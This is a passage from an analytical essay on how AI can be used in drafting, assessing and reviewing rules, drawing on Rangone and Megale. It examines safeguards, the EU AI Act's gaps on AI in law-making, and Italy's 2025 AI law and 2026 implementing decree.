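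Technical staff also make many value judgments well before a minister reads the assessment. They decide how deep the analysis should go and whether to express every effect in money or score the options on several aims, such as jobs and air quality. Rangone and Megale want people to tell the system how to weigh such things. In her 2023 article, Rangone also asked for a final step in which officials can change the analysis, for instance if it ignores the burden on small firms.

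Rangone also warns that AI relies mainly on historical data, so it can miss new firms and new risks and wrongly predict that people will go on behaving as before. Data from the four companies that rent scooters today do not cover a fifth that plans to rent scooters with seats, or fires in a new type of battery. Officials who work from old data have the same problem, but they can telephone the fifth company, or read its consultation comment if the software has not merged it with those of the other four.

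Some of the work needs no AI at all, and Rangone's example is the standard cost model, a formula for the cost of paperwork. It multiplies the time a task takes by the hourly wage, the number of firms and the number of times a year each firm does it. Say that an accident report takes 45 minutes, the employee costs 32 euros an hour, 40 companies have to report, and each has 30 serious accidents a year:

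0.75 hours × €32 × 40 companies × 30 reports = €28,800 a year

Once a person has found the duty in the text, the calculation is simple, but the result depends on the inputs. If a report really takes three hours, the cost is 115,200 euros, and only the companies can tell the agency how long a report takes.

Finding the duties in a 300-page law is slow. In 2023 Rangone knew of very few uses of AI in impact assessment and cited a Portuguese pilot. Two years later she and Megale described that project as using deep learning to search legal texts for duties to provide information and to estimate the cost of those duties with the standard cost model. Germany's Federal Statistical Office was experimenting with software that finds the passages of a draft that affect compliance costs, who has to comply and how often. Both projects automate the search that precedes the cost calculation. The EU was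 experimenting more broadly with using AI to carry out impact assessments of major proposals, which comes much closer to the judgements Rangone reserves for people. She and Megale still called the use of AI in this field limited.

If a tax law exists as code, a computer can also test an amendment automatically. Suppose people now pay 20% on income above 10,000 euros, and a government proposes 18% on income above 8,000, promising that nobody will pay more. The computer generates thousands of random incomes and calculates the tax under both versions. Someone who earns 40,000 euros would pay 5,760 instead of 6,000, but someone who earns 20,000 would pay 2,160 instead of 2,000, so the promise is false. Everyone who earns between 8,000 and 28,000 euros would pay more.

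The French National Assembly's LexImpact tool analyses tax amendments in this way. Rangone presents such testing as a use of AI, but an ordinary program can do it. The program reliably calculates what the coded law requires, but it cannot determine from the code whether an amendment would cause people to work less or hide income.

### Reviewing rules in force

Rangone considers ex post evaluation one of the most promising short-term uses of AI. Software can search a whole body of law for outdated provisions, overlaps and wrong cross-references, which takes people a very long time. It may also reduce bias, since the officials who review a rule are often those who promoted it. Sartor suggests that evaluation could become continuous, with results available as soon as data arrive.

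The results depend on what the software counts. RegData, a dataset from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, measures regulatory restrictions by counting terms such as "must", "shall", "may not", "required" and "prohibited". The scooter rule contains "must" three times, so it has three restrictions. Its exemption for companies with fewer than 50 scooters does not lower the count. If 70 of 100 rental companies are that small, only 30 have to report, but the count is the same as if all 100 did. If an official rewrote "need not report" as "shall be exempt from reporting", the count would rise to four without any change in meaning, because "shall" is counted even when it creates an exemption.

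Cary Coglianese, Gabriel Scheffler and Daniel Walters repeated RegData's method in 2021 and added a count of five terms that lift obligations: "waive", "exclude", "except", "exempt" and "variance". The added count corrects part of the error, but it would still miss "need not", and an exemption for one company would count as much as one for ten thousand.

A high count can then become an argument for repeal. Rangone warns that the results can be shaped by a deregulatory or pro-regulatory aim held by the developer or the agency that ordered the software. For example, the software will list possible deletions if the transport agency asks which provisions it could delete, but will list gaps in the same text if the agency asks which accidents the rule fails to cover. Rangone and Megale add that a faulty system could lead to the repeal of substantive provisions, such as measures to help a disadvantaged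 group.

Rangone's main example is "AI for deregulation", a pilot project that the US Department of Health and Human Services launched in 2019. The department disclosed that AI had helped it identify outdated regulations, and in November 2020 it cited the results to support a proposed rule. It also issued a rule under its "Regulatory Clean Up Initiative" without the usual public comment period. Catherine Sharkey, whom Rangone quotes, objected that there was "nary a detail" about how the AI worked or how the department had used it.

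Correcting a wrong cross-reference hardly needs a consultation. But the public cannot check that a department's change is only a correction without knowing what the software was set up to find. Skipping the comments therefore removed a safeguard where an error or a political aim in the software would have been hardest to notice. Sharkey wants agencies to publish information about the training data, how the program sorts regulations into topics, and how accurate it is.

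Counting duties and exemptions, even perfectly, measures only a rule's burden. Rangone's standard of effectiveness also requires a reviewer to ask whether the rule reached its goal, and language models do not always identify the goal correctly. *From Policy Documents to Structured Survey Responses* (2026) compared a model's descriptions of policies with those of human experts. Their descriptions of the policies' objectives overlapped highly in 41% of cases and not at all in about 36%. The model sometimes described implementation steps where the experts gave the broader aim. A review that took the scooter rule's objective to be delivering accident reports within a week could call the rule a success even if injuries had doubled.

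## Her safeguards and the gap she sees in the EU AI Act

Rangone's main safeguard in 2023 was a national law on how public bodies may use AI to make rules. This "power-conferring" legislation, as she called it, would authorise regulators to use AI for this purpose and set the limits. She found little in EU law that did so. Data protection law, for instance, required authorities to disclose automated decision-making only if it involved personal data, which a program does not need to draft a speed limit.

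### The 2023 proposal

The national law would begin with principles similar to those already in place for administration and the courts. People and AI would have complementary roles. The transport agency would have to disclose that it was using AI on the scooter rule, explain the results, check the quality of the data and protect the system from tampering.

Each regulator would then adapt these principles to its own work. An agency that receives thousands of comments needs detailed rules for sorting them, but one that consults forty banks may need hardly any. Parliaments would write their own rules, binding or not, because their procedures are more political and more flexible than an agency's.

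Rangone also wants minimum conditions for buying AI, since a company whose software shapes a rule could gain part of the power to make it. Cary Coglianese and Erik Lampmann had proposed putting such conditions in contracts, which an agency can update over time. The city of Amsterdam published standard clauses of this kind, and Canada drew up a list of suppliers chosen partly for their competence in AI ethics. Rangone would rather have authorities develop their own systems, because the work involves sensitive data and an agency can explain its own software more easily. She wants these systems to be open source so that other authorities can reuse them.

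In-house development gives an agency only partial control over a system. In the 2025 article, Megale thought it unlikely that regulators would train models on the scale of the most advanced ones. An agency will therefore usually build its own software around a company's model. It can choose the instructions and record every answer, but it cannot fully explain why the model wrote "scooters in service" instead of "scooters". The agency needs good purchasing conditions for in-house systems too.

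Finally, Rangone wanted the law to encourage experiments. She expected the quickest benefits in drafting, consultation and the review of existing rules. For less mature uses, she suggested trials in a limited field, such as taxation or public procurement. Officials would first simplify the field's existing rules with the help of AI, then write them as code, and then use the code to test amendments. Simplifying first makes sense because tests on code that contains contradictory rules would be unreliable.

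### Why a final human check is not enough

Rangone doubts that the simplest safeguard, having an official approve whatever the software produces, would work. One reason is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Suppose an official reviews how the software sorted 3,000 comments on the scooter rule. The first 200 are in the right groups, so the official skims the rest and doesn't notice that the software put the remark about the hip and the chemist's in "other".

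Rangone also cites research on the opposite mistake, which found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them err, even when the algorithms would outperform them. An official who finds the third comment wrongly sorted may discard the whole sorting and skim all 3,000 by hand. Telling officials to be more sceptical would therefore reduce over-reliance on algorithms but make this avoidance worse.

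Much of the evidence on automation bias comes from aircraft cockpits and medicine. One study on Rangone's list, by Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000), found that pairs missed problems the automation had failed to flag as often as people working alone did. This weakens the usual reply that many people look at a law before it passes. In her part of the 2025 article, Rangone argued that law-making procedures can hardly catch AI's unintended effects, even though they involve several institutions and technical bodies. The vote in Porto Alegre fits her argument. But some people in a parliament, unlike those in a cockpit, gain from finding the other side's mistakes, so the evidence probably applies better to an agency's staff than to a parliament where the opposition is fighting the bill.

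Opacity weakens the check further, because an official who cannot see why the program put two comments together can examine only the result. Holding anyone accountable also becomes harder, because the official can blame the software and its developer can point out that the official approved the result.

Rangone proposes that lawyers and computer scientists divide the tasks between software and people when they design the system, and that a person still make the final check. For example, software might report that the scooter rule overlaps with the old traffic regulation on mopeds, but a person would decide whether to repeal anything, because two rules rarely overlap completely. The computer scientist on the design team knows that the program counts every "shall", and the lawyer can point out that "shall be exempt" creates no duty.

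This is better than relying on the official's vigilance, because software that cannot delete a provision will not do so even if the official is distracted. But it moves some political choices to the design stage. For example, someone has to decide how similar two comments must be before the program merges them. A loose setting may merge small companies' objections with those of large ones. The team may choose that setting months before the consultation, without any minister knowing.

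The agency should therefore publish such settings and let people challenge them. Rangone supports part of this: she wants authorities to disclose the systems they use on comments, and wants those systems to be replicable. But she also notes that people who understand the software can write comments to exploit it. The agency could reduce this risk by publishing the exact settings after the comment period closes and allowing time for objections before it adopts the rule.

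### Three classes of use

Not every use of AI needs all these precautions. Rangone and Megale sort uses into three classes by how directly they affect the content of a rule. Megale introduced the classes in their joint 2024 chapter, and Rangone revised them in 2025. The table applies the revised classes to the scooter rule.

| Class | Examples | In the scooter rule | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
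| Core: part of the decision | Writing a rule or amendment; finding overlaps in existing rules; analysing consultation comments | Drafting the duty to report accidents; grouping the 3,000 comments | Human oversight by experts from different fields; transparency; explainability; public datasets |
| Quasi-core: between decision and support | Grouping similar amendments; impact assessment | Estimating what accident reports cost companies | Transparency; public datasets |
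| Ancillary: office support | Transcription; translation; summaries of proposals; predicting which committee should handle a bill | Transcribing a meeting with rental companies | Telling the public about the use, for example in a register |

Rangone adds that, for core uses, authorities should prefer open-source systems or justify another choice, and that AI-generated text should name its sources. She uses "public datasets" to mean data that come mainly from public institutions, with scientific papers as a second source. This condition is hard to meet because developers train large language models on far more than official data, so a strict reading would exclude nearly all of them. It could also make the scooter rule worse, because the agency needs the companies' ride figures to calculate injuries per ride.

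The borders between the classes are also open to question. An impact assessment may recommend one of the options, while an analysis of comments only supplies information about them. The assessment seems closer to the decision, yet Rangone requires fewer safeguards for it. She could reply that consultation involves people's right to be heard. She could also reply that officials remain free to reject an assessment, but they can reject comments too. She also writes that the same considerations apply to impact assessment because consultation is part of it, which blurs the border further.

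Rangone is inconsistent about quasi-core uses, her middle class. She calls the role of people "key" in impact assessment, but leaves human oversight out of her final list of safeguards for these uses. She also warns that software for grouping amendments could replace the human decision-maker, which would be a reason to class it as core.

Some ancillary uses can also affect a rule. Rangone's example of a summary tool is LLaMandement, a French language model that produces memoranda for meetings between ministries and for parliamentary sessions. If a memorandum on the scooter rule leaves out the exemption for small companies, a minister may take a position on the rule without knowing about the exemption. Translation can matter even more in the EU, where every official language version of a regulation is equally authentic. By contrast, the core class includes the program Lawmaker, even though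 it leaves every choice to the user.

Rangone says that the classification should depend on a case-by-case assessment of risk. This is the best way to use the classification. An agency could ask how much a software error would change the rule, and whether anyone would notice in time. By this test, a transcript needs little protection if the participants correct it, but a summary that replaces the original document needs a good deal.

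### What the AI Act covers

Megale, who wrote this part of the 2025 article, argues that the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, wholly or partly overlooks core and quasi-core uses. The Act does not forbid them, and Rangone would not want it to. The question is whether they count as high-risk systems, for which the Act requires human oversight, good training data, technical documentation, logs, accuracy and cybersecurity.

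Annex III of the Act, which lists the high-risk uses, does not include AI that helps officials write rules. Its entry on "democratic processes" covers only systems intended to influence elections, referendums or how people vote. The same point of the annex covers AI that helps judges research and interpret the law, so a program that helps a judge interpret a scooter rule is high-risk, but one that helps an official write the rule is not. This is the strongest evidence for the gap, because a mistake in the rule affects every scooter rider, while a mistake in a judgment mainly affects the parties.

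The European Commission can add uses to the list, but only within the areas the list already names. Megale doubts that drafting or consultation fits under "democratic processes", which he takes to mean voting and participation in decisions. But people participate in decisions through consultations, and Rangone argues in the same article that these uses threaten a "democratic and pluralistic" way of making laws. The Commission would have a fair argument for including consultation software and a weaker one for drafting tools. The EU would have to amend the Act to add a new area. Under the Act as adopted, the Commission must report by August 2028 on whether this is needed.

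Megale next considers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Their developers' duties begin when a model is placed on the market, so he suggests that an authority's own model might not be covered. But the recital he cites, in a part he does not quote, treats a developer's own model as placed on the market once the developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The recital exempts only models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. If sorting comments affects the right to be heard, as Rangone argues, that exemption would not apply.

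He also writes that authorities using systems built on a model as powerful as ChatGPT would have the same obligations as its developer. This overstates the authorities' obligations. The Act places these duties on whoever provides the model. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. An agency that buys access to a model and writes instructions for it uses far less than that. The developer has to test the model for serious dangers and document it, but nobody has to test whether it treats small rental companies fairly.

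The exemption for open-source systems matters less than Megale suggests. It does not cover high-risk systems, prohibited practices, or systems with transparency duties under Article 50. Rangone and Megale mention these exceptions in a note but mistakenly cite Article 4 instead of Article 5 for the prohibited practices. A drafting tool is not high-risk, so its main duties under the Act would be those in Article 50, which apply even if the tool is open-source. An open-source chatbot that answers questions about the scooter rule would still have to tell people that it is a machine.

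Article 50 itself does little for the people a rule affects. One duty is to inform anyone who interacts directly with an AI system. Megale favours a broad reading that would include drafting tools, but the person using such a tool is the official, who already knows it is AI. Another duty requires AI developers to mark generated text in a form that machines can detect. This duty does not cover tools that assist with standard editing or leave the meaning of a text substantially unchanged, and Megale asks where such assistance ends. The change from "scooters" to "scooters in service" would be a hard case.

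The most relevant duty is to disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, which might include a published regulation. The duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. Megale presents these conditions as alternatives, but the Act requires both. A ministry easily meets both when it publishes a regulation in its own name. The exemption therefore relies on the final human check that Rangone considers unreliable.

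The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties to 2027, while the transparency duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Fabi (2026) in *AI Act dal 2 agosto 2026, obblighi in vigore e rinvii*. The delay leaves law-making off the high-risk list. Of the four gaps Megale describes, the serious ones are this omission and the disclosure exemption.

### From national law to European codes

In 2023 Rangone still thought that some of these uses might count as high-risk. Her example was software that excludes comments because of their informal language, which could violate the right to be heard or the ban on discrimination. One set of amendments to the draft Act would have made human oversight a general principle for all AI systems. The final Act requires it only for high-risk systems, and a system that threatens rights is high-risk only if its use is on the Act's list of high-risk uses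 or it belongs to certain regulated products.

Rangone's preferred remedy changed too. In the conclusion of the 2025 article, which she wrote, she prefers European guidelines and codes of conduct to national laws. The guidelines would clarify duties such as the one on interaction. The codes would extend some high-risk requirements, on a voluntary basis, to uses the Act overlooks. She suggests including an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, which the Act requires of public bodies only for high-risk systems. Megale proposes that the Inter-Parliamentary Union, which published guidelines on AI in parliaments in 2024, could draw up a code for law-making.

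The change is meant to ensure consistency, because different national laws could give people different protection and the European AI Board has no power to revise them. This is a good argument for products sold across borders, but it is weaker for parliaments, whose procedures already differ from country to country. Rangone's 2023 proposal is better for enforceable rights, since a voluntary code gives the pedestrian whose comment disappeared nothing to rely on in court. National law could provide a right to an explanation, and a European code could supply the technical details, such as how to test a sorting program.

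### Italy's law and decree

Italy passed a national AI law in September 2025. The law, published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale as *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), contains nearly all of Rangone's principles: human decision-making power, transparency, explainability, reliable data and cybersecurity. Article 14 requires public administrations to make their use of AI traceable and to tell the people concerned how it works. AI may only support administrative decisions, and a person remains solely responsible for them.

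It is unclear how far this applies to rule-making. The duties on information and traceability concern an administration's activity in general, so they could cover a ministry that drafts a regulation with AI. But the provision on support refers to *attività provvedimentale*, a term lawyers associate mainly with administrative decisions, not regulations. Article 14 does not mention parliament. Another article forbids uses of AI that harm the democratic conduct of institutional life, without specifying who should check compliance or how. The law is much more precise about courts, where it reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law and assessing the evidence. No similar provision reserves decisions on the content of a rule to ministers or members of parliament.

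The law also states that it creates no obligations for AI systems beyond those of the AI Act. An administration could use this clause to argue for a narrow reading of Article 14. The law allows public buyers to favour suppliers that keep strategic data in Italy and are open about how they train their models. This preference is optional in the text published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale, whereas Rangone wanted minimum conditions.

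The government then prepared a decree to adapt Italian law to the AI Act. The draft of July 2026, Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), has 51 articles in five chapters, none devoted to rule-making. Its article on AI in public administration covers recruiting and training staff. The next article bars employers from dismissing anyone solely on the basis of an AI system's output. A person with the power to depart from that output must make the decision, and the worker can ask for an explanation. The draft gives no such right to a rental company that closes because of a rule that AI helped to write.

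The cabinet gave the decree final approval on 4 August, with 100 million euros for training teachers, according to Italpress' *Ok del Cdm al decreto legislativo sull'IA* (2026). It came into force on 23 October 2026 as Legislative Decree 179, according to Studio Cataldi's *L’attuazione italiana dell’AI Act*. The final text has 54 articles. Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale che cosa cambia con le nuove regole targate Ue* (2026) lists education, business, justice and workplace safety among the decree's subjects, but not rule-making. A companion decree deals with criminal law, civil liability and biometric identification, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale*. Italy has thus adopted most of Rangone's principles, but not the specific rules on AI in rule-making that she wanted to build on them.
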